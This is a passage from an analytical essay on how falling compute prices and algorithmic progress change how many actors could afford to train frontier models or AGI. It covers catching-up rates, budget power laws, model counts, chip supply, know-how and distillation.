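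Scher also estimates a different quantity from some of the others, namely how much less compute a later developer needs to match what somebody has already done. Forecasters of the frontier want to know how much better methods would improve the best models if compute stayed the same. Catching up can be faster, since the follower knows that the goal is reachable, can often read how others reached it and may be able to distil their models. The rate of catching up is what matters for latecomers to AGI, so Scher estimates the right quantity for this purpose, though his estimate is very uncertain.

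The period Ho studied was unusual, however, because developers learned between 2023 and 2025 to train models to reason at length before answering. Ho cites an estimate that puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests. A trend line fitted to two years that include such a jump will be steep, and the next two years may not include another.

A critic also objected that some of Scher's starting points, such as Grok 3, had used an extravagant amount of compute, which made them easy to match with less. When Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. Those two models therefore do not explain the result, but the weighted average is not very stable, since removing them changed it this much.

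### Gains that appear only at large scale

The most troublesome cause of disagreement is that some methods help more the bigger the model is. Before 2017, the standard design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one word after another. It was then replaced by the Transformer, which looks at many words at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 level, they estimated that the change of design alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

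Most other design changes helped only a little, and by about the same amount at every model size. Gundlach and colleagues got a gain of less than 10× from all of these together. Josephson got 3.5× from three such changes combined, using a version of GPT-2 about a tenth of the original's size. He compares this with 10× to 50× for the Transformer at large scale.

Historical rates of efficiency improvement can overstate how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls. If every developer had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then only made their models larger, a researcher comparing Transformers with LSTMs would record rising efficiency every year, because the Transformer's lead grows with size. But after the switch, a latecomer would still need just as much compute to match a 2018 Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses this example to argue that the 3× estimate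 is mostly an artefact of the method. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers.

Part of the 2.1× may therefore not measure how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper. Tadepalli separates out the part that does not depend on scale, about 2.6× over eleven years, or 9% a year. This is too low as a forecast because it leaves out better data, and because a new design as important as the Transformer would bring large savings to latecomers as well as leaders.

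The extrapolation is open to question. Ho notes that the experiments in the first version stop at 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about 10^23, a hundred thousand times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they might have found better settings for the LSTMs if they had searched more, and their result depends heavily on how LSTMs improve with size. Ho still takes the effect seriously, but he doubts that it can be the full explanation, because models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute.

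### GPT-2 for $73

In one published comparison, the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, reported that his nanochat project had beaten GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests with about three hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73 (quoted in Willison 2026).

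The 2.5× includes everything that changed, the hardware as well as the methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough breakdown:

- 6× from cheaper computing
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from software tuned to the machines
- 8× from better data

The numbers multiply to 600, but the post presents them as a plausible split, not as measurements. If they are about right, everything except the hardware improved by roughly 1.9× a year. That is close to the results of the side-by-side experiments and far below 10×.

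The project also shows how much data can matter. In the week after his announcement, Karpathy cut the training time to 2.76 hours by adjusting the recipe. A month later, he and another contributor cut it to 2.02 hours by changing the dataset.

GPT-2 is small by current standards, so the fall in its training cost wouldn't reflect any savings that appear only at large scale. It is also one of the models that hobbyists know best. The $73 excludes the experiments that people ran to find the cheap recipe, just as the $43,000 excludes OpenAI's experiments.

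### A billion-dollar run, five years later

The two rates multiply. If a dollar buys g times as much compute each year, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of a each year, a training run that initially cost C₀ costs C₀/(g × a)^t after t years. The table uses an initial cost of $1 billion and Epoch's hardware rate, g = 1.49.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (a) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
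|---|---|---|---|
| None, cheaper hardware only | $671 million | $302 million | $136 million |
| 1.57× | $427 million | $78 million | $14 million |
| 2.23× | $301 million | $27 million | $2.5 million |
| 3× | $224 million | $11 million | $560,000 |
| 6× | $112 million | $1.4 million | $17,500 |
| 10× | $67 million | $302,000 | $1,400 |

With the revised estimate of Gundlach and colleagues, 2.1× instead of 2.23×, the five-year figure is $3.3 million instead of $2.5 million.

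Almost all the uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic progress. If that rate is 3× a year, the five-year cost ranges only from $330,000 to $880,000 across Epoch's interval for the hardware rate. If the 61% rise in rents proved permanent, the cost would be about $900,000 instead of $560,000. But raising the algorithmic rate from 2.23× to 10× a year makes the run 1,800 times cheaper after five years. The price reaches $1 million in nearly six years at 2.23×, a little over four and a half at 3×, and about two and a half at 10×.

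The $1,400 figure is hard to believe. Five years at 10× a year would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100,000, so a run that now costs $1 billion would need $10,000 of computing at today's prices. At the March 2026 rental price, $10,000 would rent eight H100s, the number Karpathy used to match GPT-2, for about three weeks.

Ho has the same doubt about his own number. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10× a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient. He finds that hard to believe given how similar their designs are. Better data and gains that grow with scale may each explain much of the gap, but he is not sure that the two together are enough.

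Several of the recent gains would also be hard to repeat. Developers can remove the worst internet text from their training data only once, and Patel and Han describe this kind of filtering as using up a finite stock. Distilling a large model into a small one may not save as much the second time, since a smaller model can hold less of the larger one's information. Teaching models to reason was a big step, but matching it every year would take a steady supply of new ideas of similar size.

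Ho's interval is for the current rate of progress, and it makes little sense to hold either end constant for five years. The billion-dollar run would then cost about $4.3 million at the lower end, 2× a year, and 44 cents at the upper end, 50×.

But progress could speed up. Patel and Han report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested automated researchers would be well suited to improving training data, because they could try many datasets and see which worked best. If AI systems took over much of this work, the past rate would be a poor guide to future progress, and the $1,400 figure would be less implausible than it looks.

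Without such a change, the rows from 1.57× to 3× seem the most reasonable for a five-year projection, and they give costs from about $14 million down to $560,000. If the billion-dollar run got cheaper at GPT-2's rate of 2.5× a year, which includes hardware improvements, it would cost about $10 million, near the top of that range. Scher's much faster rates are more believable over a year or two, especially for an actor that can distil a stronger model. All these figures cover only the final training run and exclude staff and earlier failed attempts.

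## How many actors a falling cost lets in

If the cost of a training run falls from $1 billion to $10 million, the newcomers are the actors who can spend at least $10 million but less than $1 billion. There could be ninety of them or nearly ten thousand, depending on how budgets are distributed.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what falling prices do for rich and poor developers. In their model, money becomes performance in two steps. Hardware turns dollars into compute, and algorithms turn compute into performance. If i is the amount spent, H(i) is the compute it buys and A gives the performance that a training run gets from that compute, then

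performance = A(H(i))

H rises as chips get cheaper and A rises as methods improve, so the curve of performance against spending moves upward every year. One result, the access effect, is that a given level of performance costs less. Training a program to recognise photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The other result, the performance effect, is that a given budget buys a better model.

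Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the other two have models well beyond X. More actors can therefore reach a fixed capability over time, even if the same few companies always have the best models.

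The example makes three assumptions that are not quite true: everyone's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better methods, and actors can use only models they have trained themselves. Large developers' spending rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the cost of developing the best models has grown about 3.5× a year since 2020. This rise in spending widens the leaders' advantage without slowing the access effect.

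Secrecy slows the fall in costs for latecomers, who may have to rediscover the leaders' methods. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Open weights have the opposite effect, because anyone who can download a model with Capability X doesn't have to train one.

The leaders' advantage can also shrink. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further spending hardly improved them and everyone else caught up. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns to compute will have a similar effect on AI models in general. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if the gap closes, regulators may need many actors to comply.

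Pilz and colleagues conclude that the number of capable actors grows, but they do not estimate how quickly, which would require knowing the distribution of budgets.

### From budgets to a number of actors

Many measures of economic size, including company revenues and private fortunes, roughly follow a power law in their upper range. If budgets do too, the number of actors able to spend at least C is

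N(C) = N₀ × (C₀/C)^α

where N₀ is the number able to spend some reference amount C₀. The exponent α measures how quickly the number of actors grows as the price falls. Each tenfold fall in price multiplies N by 10^α, which is about 3 if α is 0.5, exactly 10 if α is 1 and about 32 if α is 1.5.

Suppose that ten actors can spend $1 billion.

| α | Able to spend $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
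|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 316 | 10,000 | 316,000 |

The argument's conclusion can depend on the choice of α. If each capable actor independently has a 0.1% chance of deliberately building unaligned AGI, then at a price of $10 million the chance that at least one does is about 10% for α = 0.5, 63% for α = 1 and over 99.99% for α = 1.5.

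Under the formula, if the price falls by a factor of r each year, N grows by a factor of r^α each year. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, N would grow each year by a factor of about 1.6 if α were 0.5, about 2.5 if α were 1, and almost 4 if α were 1.5.

Over long periods, uncertainty about α compounds uncertainty about prices. Under the moderate estimates of algorithmic progress, a $1 billion run would cost between $14 million and $560,000 after five years. Ten actors at the start would become between 85 and 420 if α is 0.5, between 700 and 18,000 if it is 1, and between 6,000 and 750,000 if it is 1.5.

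### How steeply budgets are distributed

For companies, α is close to 1. In *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes*, Robert Axtell (2001) used 1997 census data to count the American firms with at least a given number of employees. He found that α was about 1.06, and nearly the same when he measured firm size by revenue. So there are about ten times as many firms with at least 1,000 employees as with at least 10,000.

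Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2023), in *Heavy Tailed but Not Zipf*, later found that a lognormal distribution fit American firms better than a power law with an exponent near 1, and that a combination of a lognormal and a power law fit better still. In a lognormal distribution, the slope is steepest among the largest firms and flattens among smaller ones, so an α measured among giant companies would overstate how many smaller ones a large fall in price lets in.

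Private wealth has a higher exponent. Forbes counted about 3,000 billionaires in 2025, and the bank UBS counted nearly 60 million people with at least $1 million. Lowering the wealth threshold a thousandfold therefore raises the count about 20,000-fold, which makes α about 1.4. So individuals are the group that grows fastest as the price falls.

Universities have a lower α. Roughly thirty American universities spend more than $1 billion a year on research, and fewer than two hundred spend more than $100 million, which puts α at about 0.8 or less. It must fall further at lower prices, because the number of research universities is limited.

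States run out even sooner, since there are fewer than two hundred. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, would cost Brazil or Mexico between $8 million and $14 million with H100 chips. Most governments could afford that. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model. Once the price is that low, further falls add hardly any states to N.

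No single α fits all these groups. For a fall from $1 billion to $10 million, an α of 1 is a reasonable central value because companies are the most plausible newcomers in that range. Below about $1 million, individuals would outnumber everyone else, and the effective α would rise.

### Being able to pay and being ready to

All these figures overstate how many actors would spend the money on a training run. A university has already promised most of its research budget to existing staff and projects. Much of a billionaire's fortune is in shares of one company, and most of a millionaire's wealth may be in their house.

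If every actor can spend only a fraction k of its resources on training, it needs resources of C/k to afford a run that costs C. Under the power law, this multiplies N, the number of capable actors, by k^α. If actors can spend 1% of their resources, N is a hundred times smaller than if they could spend everything when α = 1, and a thousand times smaller when α = 1.5. As long as k stays constant, a given fall in cost still increases N by the same proportion.

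The five-hundredth largest company in the world by revenue takes in more than $30 billion a year, so several hundred companies could probably find $1 billion for a project they thought essential. Very few train large models, partly because a new model that only matches one they could rent or download is unlikely to earn a return. The ten actors in the example above are therefore closer to the number willing to spend $1 billion than to the number able to. If the table started instead from 500 actors able to spend that much, every figure in it would be fifty times higher.

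Somebody who wants unaligned AGI for its own sake does not need a financial return, so the number of companies that find training worthwhile is a poor guide to how many such people could pay for it. A few of these people might spend a far larger share of their fortune than any company would.

Reluctance to spend, like any other obstacle, can lower either N or p, but an estimate should count it exactly once. If N includes the hundreds of companies that could pay to train a model but have no interest in doing so, p must be lower to account for them.

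### Counting the models

Researchers have counted large models much more carefully than potential builders. The usual measure is training compute, partly because the law uses it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and an American export rule, since withdrawn, used 10^26.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found two public models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and about 30 trained with more than 10^25. It forecasts, with 90% confidence, that by the end of 2028 between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP and between 103 and 306 will exceed 10^25.

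Kumar and Manning project how much compute the world will use for training each year and assume that the largest run uses between 5% and 50% of that total. They then divide the total among models of different sizes in proportions based on past years. The larger the largest run's share, the less compute remains for other models and the fewer models pass a given threshold. They repeat the calculation with different assumptions to get the forecast's range.

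Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run from the investment in it, the price-performance of its chips and how long it lasts. It then assumes that the sizes of smaller runs will be distributed below the largest much as they have been since 2010, and samples the projected number of published models from that distribution. The count covers only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or gained many users or citations, and treats versions built on the same training run as one model.

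| Start of year | Epoch AI's median for models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 |
| 2027 | 30 |
| 2028 | 80 |
| 2030 | 235 |

The 2030 figure depends on the assumption that the largest run uses a $200 billion computing cluster. Epoch's researchers first assumed about $300 billion, but lowered it when the electricity needed for all the projected models looked unreasonable. In their conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion and there are 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. In their aggressive scenario, a $1 trillion cluster is built and there are 528 such models.

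The two forecasts are compatible. If the number grows at a steady rate between 2028 and 2030, Epoch's median is about 137 at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

It is harder to check either against what has happened since. The most detailed public list, which Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might belong on it. Only xAI's Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP among the 33. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, brings the total to three. Epoch had projected ten by the start of 2026.

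This shortfall is probably due more to secrecy than to a lack of models. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known, although the model was more than a year old. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their leading models, their training data or how long training took.

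The leading developers have enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time takes about 29,000 of them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), each of the five leading American developers had access to the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Any of them could have completed several such runs that year with less than half of its chips.

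The evidence for the lower threshold is better. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows an average of about two new models a month above 10^25 FLOP during 2024. If that pace had continued after mid-2025, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. The pace has probably risen. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months.

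Epoch's median scenario assumes that the number of notable models of all sizes grows by 18% a year. Stanford HAI's count instead fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, which is evidence against the forecasts. Epoch attributes most of an earlier decline to reporting delays, and the latest figures may also rise as researchers add models they missed.

We can also use these counts to estimate a rough α for training runs, because the cost of a run at any one date is roughly proportional to its compute. Kumar and Manning's data for 2023 include 4 models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. This implies an α of about 0.7 between 10^25 and 10^24, and about 0.45 between 10^24 and 10^23. Epoch's figures for mid-2025, with 33 models above 10^25 and at least 324 above 10^23, imply about 0.5 over that range.

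That is well below the exponent for companies. Part of the difference comes from missing data, since small models often go unrecorded. But we would also expect a difference if many organisations that could afford a small training run prefer to use someone else's model. An α of 0.5 is therefore better treated as a lower bound for ability to pay.

### Counting the developers

The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, and the rest came from Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu, Inflection and Aramco. Using 33 instead of 12 in the formula would treat each new version of ChatGPT's underlying model as a separate actor making an independent decision. At p = 1%, this would raise the chance that at least one actor builds AGI from 11% to 28%.

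The same few companies lead the wider field. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, OpenAI released 19 notable models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44% of the total. Only one notable model came from academia alone.

Other ways of counting give similar totals but different names. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a policy for handling severe risks from their models. Only six of them are among the twelve on Epoch's list, so the two lists together include eighteen companies. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to a Californian AI law, names only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's highest estimate for an OpenAI model is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below that threshold, so even a count of two is uncertain.

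Epoch's list gives a measured example of N growing. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023. By mid-2025 eleven other developers had trained a model above that threshold, so N had roughly tripled each year. For AGI, Yudkowsky guessed that five others would follow within two years.

The example understates how many organisations had caught up with GPT-4's abilities, because it holds compute constant instead of performance. DeepSeek is missing from the twelve, for instance, because DeepSeek-V3 took roughly a tenth of GPT-4's compute. But the twelve were well-funded organisations during an investment boom, and spending grew much faster than prices fell, so the tripling can't be attributed to the access effect alone.

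### A fixed target or a moving one

Kumar and Manning's other main finding is that the number of new models above a compute threshold depends on whether the threshold rises with the largest training run. Above a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, they forecast more new models each year than the year before. But if the threshold is a tenth of the largest run to date, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

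The power law shows why. If the largest run grows tenfold and the others keep the same distribution relative to it, the number within a factor of ten of the largest does not change. A fixed threshold falls further below the largest run, so more models exceed it. Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 likewise has 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, though its scenarios range from 3 to 56.

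The argument about unaligned AGI depends on how many actors can reach a fixed capability. AGI doesn't get harder to build when somebody else builds something better, so an actor ten years behind the frontier still counts if the frontier passed AGI more than ten years ago.

Even the number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows too slowly to track how many actors could build AGI, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability needs. If that requirement fell 3× a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, and far more developers can manage a training run of that size. A forecast of models above 10^26 FLOP leaves out everyone who reaches the same capability with less compute.

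The number of actors that matter depends on whether the target is a fixed level of capability. If an unaligned AGI could do serious harm only when it was nearly as capable as the best systems of its day, the relevant number would be the dozen or so developers near the frontier, and it would barely grow. Whether this is true depends on what an AGI can do once it is built, and it doesn't affect how many actors can build one.

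The cost of the first AGI is also unknown, but this affects when actors can afford to build one more than how many eventually can. If chips improve by 49% a year and the compute requirement falls 3× a year, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year, so a tenfold error in the starting cost shifts the dates by only about a year and a half.

### The limit set by the supply of chips

The supply of chips limits how many actors can train at once, even if more have the money. If one run takes a share s of all the compute available for training in some period, at most 1/s actors can complete such a run in that period. If s is 10%, the limit is ten.

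The limit is tight for frontier runs. Kumar and Manning assume that the largest run uses 5% to 50% of the world's training compute, which leaves room for 2 to 20 runs of that size a year. In Epoch's median scenario, total training compute is about five times that of the largest run, so there is room for about five at most, and fewer because smaller models also use some of the compute.

Counting the world's chips gives a looser limit on the number of training runs the size of Grok 4. Such a run needs about 146,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of peak speed. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, enough for 117 of these runs at once if every chip did nothing else. But OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. If a tenth of the world's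 chips were available for final runs, they could support about 12 at a time, or 43 a year.

If training AGI took a hundred times as much compute as Grok 4, all the chips in the world today could barely support one run at a time. N would start very low, regardless of what people could afford.

But the limit on the number of actors would not stay low for long. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at a similar rate. With the compute requirement also falling 3× a year, the limit would rise 7.5× a year, from one actor to more than 400 in three years.

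The budget power law shows when total spending could reach this limit again. If all N actors able to pay a price C did so, they would spend N × C in total, which is proportional to C^(1−α). As the price falls, the total also falls if α is below 1. If α = 1, the total stays constant, so ten runs at $1 billion cost as much as a thousand at $10 million. If α = 1.5, the total rises, and 10,000 actors paying $10 million each would spend $100 billion. The industry could supply that much compute, since Anthropic alone was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. But that many buyers would push up rents and price some of them out.

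However, the four-step argument needs only one of them to train. An actor that can outbid another for a few months of chips is capable of building, even if there aren't enough chips for everyone to build at once. The 1/s limit on builders in a given period therefore doesn't always limit N, but it does when chip owners refuse to rent to outsiders. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024.

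## What an actor needs besides money

An actor that can pay for a training run still needs people who can carry it out, methods that the leading developers may not have published, suitable data, and a supplier willing to provide the chips. An outsider can make up for lacking some of these by spending more, but no amount of money can make up for lacking the others.

### People and data

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up with them. Its evidence on hiring is discouraging for the companies with less compute. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while DeepSeek pays the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjustment for purchasing power, and companies pay far more to poach top researchers from each other.

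Experts also need chips to experiment with. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with much less compute than the leaders, use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. The price of the final run therefore understates what a newcomer has to pay. If experiments take three times as much compute as the final run, the whole project costs four times as much as the final run alone. If costs fall 4.5× a year, that delays the newcomer by about eleven months.

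An actor that wants unaligned AGI must also find experts who share its aim or hide the aim from those who don't, and anyone who finds out can leave or report it.

Data is easier to buy. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes the data industry as a low-margin business with low barriers to entry, so suppliers should appear wherever there is demand. The main difficulty is now in the later stages of training. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that developers fine-tune a model on roughly a million prompts with good answers, and that the prompts are often harder to get than the answers. Reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error, also needs carefully designed tasks.

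### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much some developers gain from know-how that others lack. They gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with the training compute of each and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the equation

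log-odds of the score = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The developer effect measures how much better a company does than small developers with the same compute, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.789, so ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. An effect of size δ therefore changes the log-odds as much as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β).

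The shared effect is 0.692 for the last period, which begins in July 2024, relative to the first, which ends in September 2023. This is equivalent to using 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5× a year, close to the older estimate of 3×. However, the effect is already 0.702 for the middle period. The regression therefore shows no shared progress after that period, which makes the annual rate uncertain.

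Differences between developers are larger. Microsoft and Nvidia get about 60 times as much out of their compute as small developers do, which accounts for the study's headline gap of up to 61×. DeepSeek's advantage is 2.3×. Mertens and colleagues found the 61× gap among smaller models, so it may not apply to a system as large as an AGI. For the companies nearest the frontier, their coefficients imply advantages of about 9× for Anthropic, 10× for OpenAI and 13× for xAI, but the margins of error are so wide that these companies could have no advantage at all.

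This "sauce" includes good datasets, engineering skill and the use of stronger models as teachers, as well as any secret algorithms, and the regression cannot separate them. Models from the same company also vary widely in efficiency. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, so even experienced developers don't reliably get the best result.

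At the frontier, compute explains 80–90% of performance. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, to GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. An actor trying to build the first AGI could therefore hardly make up for a lack of chips with clever methods.

Modest capabilities came to require much less training compute. Among major developers, the smallest training run to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for lucky guesses, shrank 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues put the fall at close to 8,000-fold when small developers are included, but they don't publish the results behind that figure.

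Even the 50-fold fall overstates the saving for somebody starting from nothing. The later model is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller one on the larger one's outputs. The figure of 10^21.4 FLOP is about right for that training alone, without the compute used to train the larger model.

The data also overstate what small developers can do on their own. On the main leaderboard, 770 of the models were built on only 211 base models, so many small developers had probably tuned somebody else's model. An outsider who trained from scratch might do worse. The study also leaves out reasoning models and relies on rough compute estimates for some closed models, though the main results hold without those estimates.

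### What a handicap costs in time

An actor that needs 61 times as much compute as a leader pays 61 times as much for the same capability. If the cost falls 4.5× a year, the price reaches the leader's original price after t years, where 4.5^t = 61. The delay is

t = ln 61 / ln 4.5 ≈ 2.7 years

Training costs fall 4.5× a year through cheaper chips and better methods combined. At that rate, a 10× handicap delays an actor by about a year and a half, and DeepSeek's 2.3× advantage over small developers equals less than seven months of progress. Poor methods therefore delay an actor without excluding it, as long as it keeps benefiting from everyone else's progress. If the leaders stopped publishing and an outsider gained only from cheaper chips, at 1.49× a year, it would need more than ten years to make up a factor of 61.

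These delays apply only to developers that can finish a model. The study includes no failed training runs, so it can't show how many would-be developers never finished a model.

### How know-how spreads

Outsiders can learn the leading developers' methods from published research, and unpublished methods from staff who change employers. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories released their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

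Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. The leaders also copy from everyone else, and a follower that learns a method on the day of release still needs months to train a model with it. These are good reasons to expect the leaders to stay ahead, but they matter less for N, which also counts actors far behind the frontier.

### Distillation and the dispute with China

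Distillation lets an outsider learn from a stronger model without knowing how its developer built it. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. Smaller student models lose more of the stronger model's ability. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

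In 2026 the American and Chinese governments disagreed over how much Chinese developers had gained from this technique. On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of illicitly extracting the abilities of its model Claude, according to Fudan University (2026). Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that OpenAI and Google also reported attacks. In April the White House accused China-backed actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

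In September, the FBI and two other American agencies went further. They named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and alleged that the Chinese government probably knew, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

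China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. Its commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Some independent researchers were also sceptical when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model, pointing to the lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

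A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents gives the best evidence of how common distillation is. The review, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

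The technical evidence fits the second view better. Lambert, who works on open models, explains that a stronger model's answers are most useful for getting a model started in a new domain, but the model still needs extensive reinforcement learning afterward. As developers do more reinforcement learning, distillation contributes a smaller share of the final performance. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, also considers distillation helpful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

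The technique probably matters more to a small newcomer than to Alibaba. Lambert expects in Interconnected that losing access to American models would set Chinese developers back only temporarily, but that independent laboratories would suffer most. American companies can close accounts and withhold their best models, but they can't stop anyone from learning from a model with open weights. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so an open one may do just as well. American developers also learn from open models. Thinking Machines trained its own base model, Inkling, but began fine-tuning it on text generated by Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

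### Starting from a released model

Open weights can also let an actor skip the first training run. Anyone who downloads a model gets the result of its developer's data, expertise and chips without having to acquire them.

One project in the Reuters review shows how much less compute it can take to train an existing model further than to train it in the first place. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, on 10,750 examples built from about 5,000 answers by o1. Alibaba had trained the model on 18 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Training a model with 72 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $13 million of H100 time at the March 2026 rental price. If the added examples averaged 2,000 tokens and the researchers went through them three times, the extra training took about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP,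 which would cost less than $50.

Fifty dollars buys an adjustment to what a model can already do. It doesn't turn a weak model into an AGI. The cost that matters for N is therefore the cheaper of two routes:

cost of AGI = the smaller of (training from scratch, closing the gap between the best available model and AGI)

As long as released models are far below AGI, the second route may save little, because closing the gap could take a huge training run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report* that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. An actor that wants to go beyond a released model would have to master those techniques too.

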